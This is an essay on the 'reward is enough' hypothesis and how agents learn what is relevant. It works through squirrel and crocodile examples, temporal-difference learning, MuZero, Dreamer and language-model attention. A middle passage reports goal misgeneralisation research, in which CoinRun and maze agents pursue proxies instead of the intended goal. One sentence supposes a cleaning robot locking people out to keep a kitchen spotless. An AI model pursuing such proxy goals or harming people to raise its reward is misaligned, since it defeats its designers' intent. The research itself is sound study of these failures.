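# The "Reward Is Enough" Hypothesis and the Question of What Matters to an Agent

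## What the reward-is-enough hypothesis says

The reward-is-enough hypothesis holds that perception, language, social skill and the other abilities that people count as intelligent all serve to maximise a single numerical reward. It comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) that studies how a system can learn by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed the hypothesis in *Reward is enough*, published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* (volume 299, article 103535). All four authors worked at the AI company DeepMind, and one of them, Richard Sutton, had co-written the textbook that set out the field's standard protocol.

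"Reward Is Enough" argues against the usual practice in AI research of setting separate problems for each ability, such as parsing and sentiment analysis for language, object recognition for perception, and finding the equilibrium of a game for social intelligence. This practice produced good parsers and object recognisers but no obvious way to combine them into one system. A lecturer at McGill University presents the article to students as a thought experiment about whether pursuing reward could replace all these problems with a single one.

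The proposal also bears on the older question of relevance. An intelligent system has to attend to the few facts that matter to what it is doing and ignore nearly all the others. If Silver and colleagues are right, the only goal it needs for this is to increase a number, its reward. Their opponents think that facts can be relevant only to a system that has something to lose.

### The kitchen robot

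The article's two main examples are a squirrel and a kitchen robot whose only goal is cleanliness. In the robot example, the agent is only the part that makes decisions. Everything else belongs to the environment, including the robot's arms and cameras, the plates, and the children who spill things. At each time step *t*, the agent receives an observation Oₜ, such as a camera image, and outputs an action Aₜ, such as a motor command.

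The history Hₜ is the sequence O₁, A₁, O₂, A₂ and so on up to Oₜ. The agent is a rule α that chooses an action based on the history, Aₜ = α(Hₜ). Reinforcement learning researchers call such a rule a policy. The environment is a second rule, Oₜ₊₁ = ε(Hₜ, Aₜ, ηₜ), which determines the next observation from the history, the latest action and a random element ηₜ. Silver and colleagues add two limits that matter a good deal for relevance. The agent has bounded capacity, such as a fixed amount of memory, and the environment keeps running while the agent computes.

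One observation is special. The reward Rₜ is a scalar, meaning a single number as opposed to a list, and it measures progress towards the goal at that moment. For the kitchen robot it might come from a person who inspects the kitchen now and then. The agent's task is to maximise the return, which is the total of the rewards over time. Often later rewards count for less, as in

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

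where the discount γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward that arrives ten steps later than another counts for about 35% as much. Since chance plays a part, the agent maximises the return it can expect on average. The difference between reward and return is what makes the problem interesting. A robot that stops scrubbing in order to talk a child out of throwing porridge gives up a little cleanliness now for more of it later.

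Rewards can be rare, so many agents also learn a value function, which predicts the return from the current situation onwards. Sutton explains this with chess in AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), an interview by the psychologist Stephen Hanson. Every reward is zero until the game ends, but players sense throughout whether they are doing better or worse, and the value function represents that sense as a number.

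### Three claims that go by similar names

Arguments about "reward is enough" tend to run together three claims, and an objection to one of them may leave the other two untouched.

Sutton's reward hypothesis, which dates from 2004, holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single received number, the reward. On this view, for any goal, there is some reward signal such that maximising it is equivalent to pursuing the goal. This is disputed. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) derive the exact conditions on preferences under which it holds. *The Reward Hypothesis is False* contains a proof that some natural tasks fall outside it. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) list it among the dogmas of their field. The reward hypothesis does not cover how agents learn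 to achieve goals, so a reward could perfectly express the goal of a clean kitchen even if no agent ever learned to clean one.

The reward-is-enough hypothesis starts from a goal already expressed as a reward and concerns what it takes to pursue that goal. "Reward Is Enough" says that intelligence and its associated abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward", which means that an agent has them because they help it collect reward in its environment. In a footnote, Silver and colleagues distinguish this from the reward hypothesis, since theirs is about the abilities that arise implicitly from pursuing any one goal. Their hypothesis can therefore hold even if the reward hypothesis fails for some human purposes that can't be expressed as a single number, because perception and language might still arise from pursuing a purpose that can.

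"Reward Is Enough" claims that an agent pursuing a simple reward will have to learn abilities that nobody rewards directly. A kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness, for example, cannot do well without telling a clean fork from a dirty one. This claim is much stronger than the trivial one that a designer can induce almost any behaviour by rewarding exactly that behaviour, such as naming utensils correctly. The paper also holds that the choice of reward does not matter much. It suggests that an agent that receives +1 for each round pebble it collects might, to do this really well, have to understand tides, persuade people to help, and perhaps found a pebble-collecting corporation.

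"Reward Is Enough" defines a "good" agent as one that succeeds in maximising its return, perhaps with algorithms that no one has discovered yet. If high return in some environment is impossible without language, it is true by definition that an agent that gets high return there has language. Sutton comes close to granting this in the interview, where he says that a general ability to maximise reward is intelligence "almost by definition". The substantive premise is that rich environments make a wide range of abilities necessary, even for simple rewards. That seems plausible for the human world as a whole, but less so for any particular part of it. For example, a robot rewarded for keeping a kitchen spotless doesn't need conversation if it can do so by locking everyone out. An agent needs only the abilities required by the best available way to get reward, and a designer may be wrong about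 which way that is.

The third claim is a conjecture about method. Silver and colleagues expect that powerful agents that learn by trial and error will in practice become generally intelligent if their environment is complex enough. They point to AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, whose reward in Go was zero until the last move and then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. From that signal it learned openings, tactics and how to balance influence against territory. Other agents learned object recognition and navigation from Atari video game scores, or learned to regrasp objects from a reward for successful grips. Silver and colleagues concede that these settings are far narrower than the natural world.

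"Reward Is Enough" also offers no theoretical guarantee of sample efficiency, meaning how much experience an agent would need to learn. The speed of learning depends on the environment, the algorithm and its built-in assumptions, and one can construct environments in which learning fails. An agent might in principle be able to learn everything needed to work in a kitchen, but require more experience than it could ever get. When Hanson complained that the article doesn't explain how an agent builds internal models of the world, Sutton replied that reward is enough "for the problem" and "not for the solution".

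So the conjecture could be false even if the reward-is-enough hypothesis is true. For example, a newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it has had any chance to learn about lions, and Silver and colleagues accept that such knowledge has to come from evolution (or, in a machine, from a designer). Running away still serves the gazelle's reward, but the gazelle didn't learn to do it by maximising that reward.

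### Which abilities the article covers

"Reward Is Enough" makes a separate case for each of seven abilities: knowledge and learning, perception, social intelligence, language, generalisation, imitation, and general intelligence. Each case takes the usual specialised definition of the ability, lists things it leaves out, and suggests that an agent in a rich environment would need the fuller version to get its reward. The kitchen robot, for example, uses language to predict a future mess from what people are saying, and social intelligence to get young children to make less mess. The article claims as one advantage of this approach that it explains why an ability exists (animals tell crocodiles from logs to avoid being eaten), while a specialised objective only describes what the ability does.

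Beyond the seven abilities it discusses, "Reward Is Enough" lists attention and common sense in one sentence, together with memory, imagination, reasoning, creativity and emotions, as others for the reader to consider. This brief treatment leaves an awkward gap, because the problem of relevance is hardest in attention and common sense. Anyone who wants a reward-based account of relevance has to reconstruct it, mainly from the passages on knowledge and perception. In the first, Silver and colleagues observe that an agent in a rich world could use far more knowledge than it has room for, so what it learns has to fit its own circumstances. In the second, they observe that looking has drawbacks and that the usefulness of what an agent sees depends on what it is doing.

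### The frame problem

Philosophers and AI researchers call the difficulty about relevance the frame problem. It began as a puzzle in logic in 1969, when John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes were working on formulas that describe actions, from which a computer could deduce what would be true afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains the puzzle with just two such formulas, one for painting an object and one for moving it. Suppose a red cup is in the house, and someone paints it blue and carries it into the garden. Any person would conclude that the cup is now blue and in the garden. The formulas imply only that it is in the garden, because they don't rule out that carrying a cup changes its colour.

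The designer can add a formula to specify that moving an object doesn't change its colour, and another to specify that painting it doesn't change its position. But most actions leave most properties unchanged, so M actions and N properties require nearly M × N extra formulas. With a hundred actions and a thousand properties, that is close to 100,000 statements about what doesn't change. Logicians have since found ways to replace these with a single default rule that things stay the same unless there is evidence to the contrary, and according to the encyclopedia entry, the technical puzzle is more or less solved.

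Philosophers borrowed the name "frame problem" for something broader, though Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, describes their objections as only superficially related to the original problem. When a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard, it must update its vast store of facts about its surroundings. The cup has moved, and so has any spoon in it, but the teapot and the room temperature have not changed. Checking every stored fact each time a motor turns would take far too long, so the robot should check only the relevant ones, and it needs a way to know which those are.

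Which consequence matters depends on what the robot is doing. If it is making tea, the important consequence is that it can now fill the cup, whereas if it is cleaning the cupboard, it is the bare patch of shelf where the cup stood. A designer could try to write down what is relevant in each context, but the robot would still have to recognise which context it is in. To do that, it would have to use features it had already picked out as relevant in light of some wider context, a problem the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus described as "a regress of contexts". The philosopher Jerry Fodor added that there is no limit in advance on what might turn out to matter. In its broad sense, the frame problem is how a system finds what is relevant without first examining everything that is not.

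Part of this puzzle depends on picturing the mind as a store of sentences. An agent that learns a policy with a neural network need not have such a store, so it never has to work through the list. It still has to respond to some features of a situation and ignore others, with limited memory and time, in situations that nobody described to it beforehand. A defender of reward might begin with the cup example. The event in the cupboard is the same in both cases and only the robot's goal changes, so the goal at least partly determines what is relevant, though this leaves open what kind of goal is needed.

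### Thin goals and concerns of the agent's own

Sutton's own definition of a goal is easy to satisfy. A system achieves goals if people understand it more usefully through its outcomes than through its mechanisms, so whether it has a goal depends partly on the observer. A reader's notes on his 2020 paper about McCarthy's definition of intelligence, *sutton2020john*, explain this with a thermostat. The person who lives in the house sees the thermostat as trying to keep the temperature steady, while the person who comes to repair it thinks about its mechanism and sees no goal.

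A thin goal is, roughly, any quantity that the system's behaviour tends to increase. The cleanliness score and the number of pebbles are both thin goals.

A concern of the agent's own is a goal it has because something is at stake for it, not because a designer assigned it. The usual examples are living things. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) describes an organism's terminal goal as persisting long enough to replicate. A bacterium's movement towards or away from chemicals and its regulation of temperature and acidity are instrumental goals that serve this one. If it does badly enough at them, it ceases to exist, whereas a kitchen robot that does badly just receives a low reward.

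This distinction differs from the one Bowling and colleagues draw between subjective and objective goals. They call a goal subjective if the reward can be computed from the agent's own observations, and objective if an outside observer, such as the designer, supplies it. Cleanliness as judged by a human inspector is an objective goal. If a dirt detector replaces the inspector and its readings are among the robot's observations, the goal becomes subjective. But the robot has no more at stake than before, so the goal is still a thin one and not a concern.

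Hanson put a similar question to Sutton, asking what AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, felt when it won. He suggested that treating reward as just part of an algorithm leaves out the evolutionary mechanism that allows living things to exist. Sutton answered that a rise in the value function, which predicts reward, feels good and a fall feels bad. He agreed that a future robot ought to have a great sense of well-being as its value function goes up. Someone who believes that thin goals suffice can accept this answer, but someone who doesn't will say that Sutton has described how a prediction changes without explaining why the change should matter to the machine.

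The two sides disagree about whether a system whose only goal is to increase a number can learn to tell what is relevant in situations that no one framed for it in advance, or whether this requires an agent for which something is at stake. If the disagreement is about performance, a robot that could cope with any kitchen, including unusual ones, would go a long way towards settling it. But the disagreement may also be about what it means for a fact to be relevant *to* someone, which even a flawless robot would not settle.

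## How maximising reward could settle what is relevant

Silver and colleagues give an example that illustrates most of a reward-based account of relevance. A crocodile in a river can look a lot like a log, and the harm from confusing the two depends on what the agent is doing, such as whether it is walking or swimming and whether it would then fight or flee.

Suppose one log-like shape in a hundred is a crocodile, and a careful look uses time and energy worth 1 unit of reward. On the bank, the agent has a head start, so mistaking a crocodile for a log loses it 20 units. Not looking then loses 0.2 units on average, which is less than the agent would lose by looking. In the water, the same mistake loses 1,000 units, so not looking loses 10 on average and the agent should look, even though the shape and the odds are the same. An agent that is going to swim away from anything that floats gains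 nothing from looking.

Rich environments contain many such pairs. A distinction pays when an agent that treats the two sides differently collects more reward than one that treats them alike. This suggests a definition:

relevance of a feature = best expected return if the agent can use the feature − best expected return if it cannot

Decision theorists call this quantity the value of information. It is never negative for a feature the agent can observe without penalty, because the agent can always ignore what it observes. The definition requires only that the agent have a goal in a minimal sense, though some philosophers deny that anything can be relevant to an algorithm.

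### The squirrel and the nuts

The squirrel in "Reward Is Enough" has satiation as its reward, so it needs to identify good nuts. Suppose the reward is 10 for storing a sound nut, −2 for storing a rotten one, and 0 for leaving a nut on the ground. Half of the nuts are sound, and the sound ones are heavier. If the squirrel stores every nut, it gets an average of ½ × 10 − ½ × 2 = 4 per nut. If it weighs each nut and stores only the heavy ones, it gets ½ × 10 = 5, so using weight adds 1 per nut. The colour of the leaves overhead has no connection with rot, so using it adds nothing, and its relevance is 0.

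In a good year, when 95% of the nuts are sound, storing everything yields a reward of 9.4 per nut and testing first yields 9.5, so the test adds only 0.1. If the effort of lifting and shaking a nut reduces the reward by 0.3, the squirrel should skip the test. Weight still separates sound nuts from rotten ones perfectly, but with that effort included, testing increases the reward only when more than 15% of the nuts are rotten.

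A feature can also be informative but irrelevant, even if checking it takes no effort. In the year when half the nuts are sound, suppose the weight test is wrong for one nut in five. A squirrel that follows the test then averages 3.8 per nut, less than the 4 it gets by storing everything. Even a nut that feels light is worth storing on average, so the squirrel should store every nut regardless of how heavy it feels.

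Engineers use much the same idea. In *Framing Relevance for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Rakow (2023) considers a self-driving car approaching a pedestrian crossing. The car has to slow down for people who want to cross, regardless of their number or the colour of their shirts. But if it also aims to save time, the size of the group becomes relevant, because a large group takes longer to cross and a detour might be quicker. Rakow counts a combination of observations, knowledge and possible beliefs as relevant if leaving out any part of it would make the system perform worse.

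Features need to be tested in combination because some are relevant only together. Suppose the heavy nuts are sound on the north slope and the light ones are sound on the south slope. A squirrel that knows only the weight or only the slope does no better than 4, while one that knows both gets 5. The relevance is therefore 0 for each feature tested alone and 1 for the two together.

### How an agent could learn this

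A squirrel does not do these sums, and neither does a reinforcement learning agent. The agent has to become sensitive to the right features through experience, although the reward often arrives long after the moment when the feature was visible. The classic method for this is temporal-difference learning, which Sutton published in 1988. The agent keeps an estimate V(s) of the return it can expect from each situation s. When it moves from s to the next situation s′ and receives reward r, it corrects the estimate:

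V(s) ← V(s) + k [ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

The expression in square brackets is the prediction error, the gap between what the agent expected and what it now has reason to expect. The step size k, between 0 and 1, sets how much of this gap the agent closes in each update, and γ is the discount on later rewards.

Suppose a squirrel repeatedly sees an oak tree, then finds a nut under it, then feels that the nut is heavy, and then eats it for a reward of 10. All the estimates start at 0, k is ½, and there is no discount. The estimates after each visit are:

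| Visit | Oak tree | Nut on the ground | Heavy nut in the paw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 5 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 3.13 | 6.88 | 9.38 |

On the first visit, only the heavy nut, the last cue before the meal, gains any value. On the second, the nut on the ground gains some because it leads to a heavy nut, and by the third, the oak does too. With more visits, all three estimates approach 10. The squirrel now has a reason to walk towards oaks, though it never received a reward for seeing one.

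An agent that observes many features cannot keep a separate estimate for every situation, so it computes the estimate from the features. In the simplest case, it gives each feature a weight and adds up the weights of those present. Each prediction error then adjusts those weights, which over time makes the agent more sensitive to relevant features. The weight for heaviness grows because heaviness repeatedly accompanies good surprises, while the weight for yellow leaves stays near zero because they accompany good and bad surprises equally often.

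Learning values identifies what is relevant only roughly, because it finds whatever predicts reward, and some of that makes no difference to any choice. If snow makes every nut less valuable, snow will get a weight because it helps to predict the return, even if the squirrel should store the same nuts with or without it. Agents that estimate a separate value for each action come closer, since a feature affects their choice only if it changes which action has the highest estimate. The agent also has to try actions whose value it doesn't know, because a squirrel that has never lifted a nut before deciding whether to store it can't discover that lifting helps.

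### Merging situations, and MuZero

If leaf colour makes no difference, the agent can treat situations that differ only in leaf colour as the same, which researchers call state abstraction. Suppose the squirrel can distinguish two nut weights, five leaf colours and eight wind directions, which makes 80 situations. If only weight affects the value of storing a nut, the squirrel can merge these into two situations and learn about 40 of the original ones from each nut.

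Merging situations has two drawbacks. The agent needs to know the situations' values to tell which ones it can merge, so in practice it has to learn both together. The merging also suits only one reward. If the squirrel later needs dry leaves to line its nest, leaf colour matters a great deal, but the squirrel may have stopped registering it. A cautious agent can merge only those situations that also lead to the same later situations, which preserves more information but leaves more situations to learn about.

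MuZero, which DeepMind published in 2020, is probably the purest example of relevance by reward in a working program. Its predecessor AlphaZero used the rules of the game to look ahead, but MuZero had to learn its own model to do this. One part of its neural network turns the observation into a list of numbers, the hidden state. Another part predicts the reward and the next hidden state from a hidden state and a possible action. The last part predicts the value of a hidden state and which actions are worth considering there (the policy). Training adjusts all the parts so that the predicted rewards, values and policies match what the program later observed or worked out by searching.

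MuZero's training does not require it to reconstruct the board or the screen, so its hidden state can leave out a flickering background that has no bearing on reward, value or policy. MuZero matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi, and set a new record across 57 Atari games. So at least in these games, an agent can do extremely well with a model of the world trained only on what bears on reward.

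Later work has partly moved away from this. Danijar Hafner and colleagues published the third version of their program Dreamer in *Nature* in 2025. It learned over 150 tasks with the same settings and was the first program to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human examples. Its model predicts rewards too, but it also has to reconstruct the agent's observations, whether or not they affect the reward. Performance fell far more when Hafner and colleagues stopped the reconstruction signal from shaping the model than when they stopped the reward signal from doing so. Reward still determines what Dreamer does, but most of what it can detect comes from learning to predict its observations.

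### Features that no one listed

The squirrel calculation began with features that someone had already chosen as candidates: weight, leaf colour and slope. This may matter little with three features, but thirty yes-or-no features have 2³⁰ combinations, over a billion. A squirrel that met a new combination every second would need 34 years to see them all. It also can't save time by testing features one at a time, because weight and slope were valuable only together.

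Neural networks avoid the worst of this because they don't treat each combination separately. They tend to give similar situations similar values, which lets them generalise from the few combinations they encounter. This works only if the network's measure of similarity suits the problem, and that measure does not come from the reward.

Rakow's framework clearly has the list problem. It takes as given a model of the world in which the system will operate, and it requires the designers to fix in advance which objects and relationships the system can have beliefs about. Within those limits, an algorithm can work out which combinations are relevant. Rakow leaves the aspects of the world that the model omits to later stages of design, but people who worry about the frame problem are concerned with those aspects.

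A similar limit applies to the senses. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, observes that trial and error with occasional human feedback cannot help a self-driving car to invent a lidar sensor, which measures distance with a laser. Engineers chose lidar because they already knew that distance mattered. The best reply for a defender of reward is that the inputs can be very raw. Atari agents receive only the pixels on the screen and have to build features such as "ball" or "enemy" themselves, so a human doesn't have to pick out everything relevant beforehand. But an agent builds features only to the extent that its training gives it a reason to.

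### The coin and the wall

CoinRun is a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, gets past enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 versions of the level for 200 million time steps. The only reward was 10 for collecting the coin, which was always at the far right, next to a wall. The researchers then put the coin in random places without training the agents further.

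The agents still dodged the obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which the agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Agents sometimes hit the coin by accident on the way, so the raw success rate can be misleading. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with a baseline of 55.50%. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

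Langosco and colleagues also examined the agent's two parts, a critic that estimated value and an actor that chose the moves. On 950 images from different stages of the levels, the critic's estimates were much higher near the end, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference. They then made the final wall permeable. The critic gave the highest value to standing at the wall, but the actor went through it and kept going right in all 114 cases. So the two parts had learned different substitutes for the coin.

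The other experiments used mazes and came out much the same way:

- An agent trained with cheese always in the top right corner went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere.
- An agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and chose the gem 89% of the time.
- An agent rewarded for opening chests, in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, went on hoarding keys when there were twice as many keys as chests. Sometimes it even tried to collect the keys shown in its own inventory display.

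By the definition above, the CoinRun agent did learn what was relevant in training. An agent that could not see the coin would have earned just as much there by running to the right, so the coin's relevance was exactly 0. The definition compares *expected* returns, which are always taken over some range of situations, and over the training levels the agent was right to ignore the coin. Its designers wanted it to be sensitive to what would matter in levels it had never seen, but the reward it received did not distinguish that sensitivity from running right.

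More varied training helps a lot. In the experiments of Langosco and colleagues, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level could find coins anywhere in it. But a small share of varied levels isn't always enough, and Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove why in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. If returns run from 0 to 1 and 1% of the training mazes have the cheese away from the corner, an agent that always heads for the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible return may therefore produce this agent. The proof shows only that this can happen, but it did happen in their experiments. To avoid it, standard training needed about 10% of levels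 to distinguish the intended goal from the shortcut in two of their three small maze worlds, and about 1% in the other.

To prevent this failure, Abdel Sadek and colleagues change the levels the agent trains on. A second program looks for levels with high regret, where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return, and makes the agent practise on those. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret in mazes where the cheese is elsewhere, so the program supplies more of them. With perfect optimisation, this provably prevents the failure. In practice, the method worked better than standard training in most cases, but one version did worse in the keys-and-chests world when the second program misjudged the best possible return. The strongest version, which could edit levels and knew the true best return, succeeded whenever the training set contained levels that exposed the failure,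 even if they made up only one in 100,000. If there were none, it worked only when the edits could create them. The method also assumes that the reward is reliable in these rare levels. It therefore finds neglected distinctions automatically, but only among levels that someone has made it possible to generate.

Newer results suggest that reliance on such shortcuts is common. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) gave agents simpler versions of the Atari games they had trained on. The agents' scores fell sharply, but people's did not. The problem also occurs in language models trained by reinforcement learning to use tools. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a meaningless tag raised the rate of needless web searches by up to 39.2 percentage points.

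Silver and colleagues could fairly reply that the agent they imagine keeps learning throughout its life, whereas the CoinRun agents received no more reward once the coin had moved. If an agent went on receiving reward, it would find that running to the wall no longer earned any, and the coin would start to matter. The experiments therefore show only that reward in one set of situations doesn't settle what is relevant in another. This reply seems right, but continued learning doesn't help an agent on its first encounter with a danger, and a first encounter with a crocodile may kill it.

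The coin also doesn't show that an agent needs something at stake to get relevance right. Langosco and colleagues point out that evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but people mostly care about proxies such as food and love. Living things have plenty at stake, and they still pursue proxies. Reward may not be the only way to correct an agent that does this, since the modified agent in *CoinRun* kept learning in the new levels without any information about reward, and it went back for the coin where the standard agent stayed stuck.

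### Consistency with reward is not evidence for it

In TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence*, the cognitive scientist Herbert Roitblat objects to how Silver and colleagues argue for their hypothesis. They observe an ability, describe how it could help to collect reward, and count this in the hypothesis's favour. Roitblat compares them to Voltaire's Dr Pangloss, who concluded that noses exist to hold up spectacles. He also uses an example from the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin. The decorated triangular spaces between the arches of St Mark's in Venice look as if someone designed the building around them, but they are left over from putting a dome on arches. An ability might likewise be a by-product of something else, and a story about its usefulness would sound just as convincing.

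This objection is hard to answer for the squirrel and for people, because "Reward Is Enough" mostly offers plausible stories about them, and one could tell such a story about almost any ability. With artificial agents, researchers can test the explanation by changing the reward or the environment. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in 2% of the training levels, agents became sensitive to it. This result is evidence that reward shaped what the agents noticed, rather than merely being consistent with that idea. But in the same experiments, the actor's habit of running through the wall and onwards was a by-product. It never earned anything in training, where the wall was solid, so explaining it by the reward it brought would be Pangloss's mistake.

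Roitblat's other main objection is that reward selects among alternatives but cannot create them. A mouse thrown into a cave doesn't learn to fly and use sonar like a bat. He argues that AlphaZero did not start from nothing, because its designers gave it the rules, a way of searching through moves, and a network that takes a board position and outputs probabilities for moves. It never had to discover that it was playing a game, that players take turns, or that it shouldn't throw the board on the floor.

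Roitblat's charge is partly out of date and partly sound. MuZero learned without the rules that AlphaZero used to look ahead, and the same method handled Atari games, which are very different from Go. AlphaZero's designers supplied every legal move, but it found opening sequences that no one had supplied, so selection among small actions can produce large novelties. However, MuZero's designers chose its inputs, its set of actions and its search method. The sound part of the charge, as it applies to relevance, is that reward can strengthen only distinctions that the agent's inputs and network can represent.

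### Behaviourism and economic man

Glukhov, an AI researcher at the bank JPMorgan Chase, thinks the hypothesis revives two older theories that failed. One is behaviourism, the programme in psychology associated with B. F. Skinner, which explained what animals and people do by the rewards and punishments they have received. Stimuli correspond to observations, responses to actions, and reinforcement to reward. Silver and colleagues had anticipated the comparison and argued that reinforcement learning differs because it allows the agent "to construct and use internal state", such as memories and models. Glukhov answers that even radical behaviourists did not deny that internal states exist, but only regarded them as secondary.

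The reply succeeds as a description of how agents work, because MuZero plans by running its internal model forward, and one could not predict its moves from a list of past rewards without knowing about that model. But the reward-is-enough hypothesis explains things in terms of reward and environment, and Silver and colleagues call it agnostic about the nature of the agent. That is quite close to what Glukhov attributes to Skinner. The coin experiments count against leaving the agent out, since the actor and the critic learned different proxies from the same rewards in the same levels.

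The other failed theory is *Homo economicus*, the rational pursuer of wealth in economic models. Glukhov's counterexamples are the typical innovator, whose expected gain is probably negligible or slightly negative, and the typical criminal, who would earn more over a lifetime by doing something else. He adds that a reward maximiser must be able to compute its reward function before it acts, and that people in these positions can't, so they rely on habits, norms and rules of thumb.

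Temporal-difference learners don't compute anything of the kind beforehand. They start with bad estimates and improve them, so this part of the objection doesn't apply to them. Glukhov's stronger point is that learning from results takes many attempts, and few people start enough companies to learn that way. Silver and colleagues can respond by appealing to bounded agents, since they draw on work that defines rational behaviour as running the best program available within an agent's limits of memory and time. That program may well be a rule of thumb, like the one the squirrel follows when it stops testing nuts in a good year.

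This reply explains too much. If a criminal's choices fail to maximise income, a defender of the hypothesis can say that the criminal lacked the capacity to work out the alternatives, or that his reward was something other than money. Without an independent measure of the limits or of the reward, nothing the criminal did could count against the hypothesis, so Roitblat's complaint still applies. This is less of a problem for machines, because designers know how much memory an agent has and what reward it receives.

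Glukhov's most useful objection about relevance concerns habituation, which is learning *not* to respond to an irrelevant stimulus. He thinks this needs mechanisms beyond standard reinforcement learning, because a stimulus that is irrelevant now may become relevant again. In the good year, for example, the squirrel rightly stops testing the weight of nuts. If rot then returns and half the nuts are bad, it loses 0.7 per nut by not testing (testing would gain it 1 and lose it 0.3), and it may not find out until it opens its store in winter. It could protect itself by testing one nut in twenty throughout the good year, for a net loss of only 0.01 per nut.

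Reinforcement learning agents do explore in this way, so it seems too strong to say that they cannot habituate. But how often an agent should check the features it ignores depends on how often the world changes, and a squirrel that has only known good years cannot learn that from experience. The squirrel has to get the rate from evolution, and an artificial agent has to get it from its designer. Evolution or the designer also has to determine which ignored features the agent keeps checking. Checking one nut in twenty takes little effort when weight is the only feature to check, but much more when there are thousands.

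Silver and colleagues also consider whether a single number carries too little information for an agent to learn all this. They answer that an agent can use other signals to help it collect reward later. These include its own value estimates, as in the table above, where the squirrel learned about the nut on the ground from the heavy nut. An agent can also learn by predicting future observations and by watching other agents. A reader commenting on the TechTalks article says that people similarly learn a good deal through exposure and use it only when doing so brings a reward.

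This is the most convincing of the replies, and Dreamer's results support it. It also changes the account of relevance. If an agent learns most of its distinctions by predicting what it will observe, it can learn to notice leaf colour before leaf colour has affected its reward, and can use that distinction once nest-building makes it relevant. Reward then decides which distinctions the agent acts on, but no longer produces most of them.

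## Relevance learned from human text, and what reward adds

Dreamer learned most of its distinctions by predicting its observations, but it received rewards throughout. Large language models receive no reward for most of their training. They only predict text that people have written, yet they learn to tell what matters in a great many situations. Researchers can therefore use them to test the reward-is-enough hypothesis by asking how much a system learns about relevance without reward, and what adding reward changes.

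### How predicting words trains attention

A language model reads a passage and gives a probability to every word that could come next. (Strictly, it works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) Training compares this prediction with the word the writer actually used. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to that word. Suppose a story runs as follows:

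*The squirrel buried its nuts by the oak, not the birch. It rained all night. In the morning the squirrel went to dig by the …*

A model that goes only by how common words are might give "oak" a probability of 1%, for a loss of 4.6. A model that uses the first sentence might give it 60%, for a loss of 0.5. The rain has no bearing on the last word, so using it saves nothing. This suggests a definition of the same form as the one for reward:

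relevance of an earlier word = expected loss if the model cannot use it − expected loss if it can

Most language models are transformers, a 2017 design whose central mechanism is called attention. At the final "the", the network computes a score s for each earlier word and converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. The share of word j is exp(sⱼ) divided by the sum of exp(s) over all the earlier words. The network then takes in information from those words in proportion to their shares. If the only earlier words were "oak", "birch", "rained" and "night", equal scores would give each of them 25%. Scores of 3, 1, 0 and 0 would give them 81%, 11%, 4% and 4%.

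Training raises a word's score if its contribution would have reduced the loss more than the current mixture did, and lowers it if the contribution would have helped less. The network learns this without anyone marking the relevant words. Because it computes scores from learned features of the words, what it learns here carries over to other stories about burying and digging.

Text is a good source for learning relevance because its writers have already done much of the selecting. Someone who describes taking a cup from a cupboard goes on to mention the tea, and hardly ever mentions that the teapot stayed where it was. A model that predicts such sentences well has learned much of what solving the frame problem requires, at least for situations people write about. But it has learned what a writer would mention next, which isn't always what a person in the situation needs to notice, because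 writers leave out what everyone knows and sometimes hide what matters most, as detective novelists do with the decisive clue.

Theologitis, Light and colleagues (2026), in *Realize What Matters*, give a good example of relevance that takes work to find. They ask how many people Dracula killed in Bram Stoker's novel, which consists of letters, diaries and newspaper cuttings. One cutting reports an unidentified corpse tied to the helm of a ship. It seems unconnected until one reads the captain's log, in which he plans to tie his hands to the wheel. In their system, R3CON, a language model summarises what each document contributes to the question, then rereads every document alongside the summaries of all the others. On the second reading, it identifies the corpse as the captain.

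R3CON found all 13 victims, while nine rival systems got the deaths aboard the ship wrong. On a benchmark whose questions draw on hundreds of documents, it beat the strongest rival by about 20 percentage points. This suggests a language model can judge relevance to a question rather well, but people supplied the question and arranged the second reading. The models had very probably also been trained with some reinforcement learning, so the result doesn't show what training on prediction alone can do.

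### What prediction leaves open

In 2021, Silver and colleagues considered prediction as an alternative to reward and rejected it. They granted that prediction can help an agent understand its experience, but objected that it provides no principle for choosing actions.

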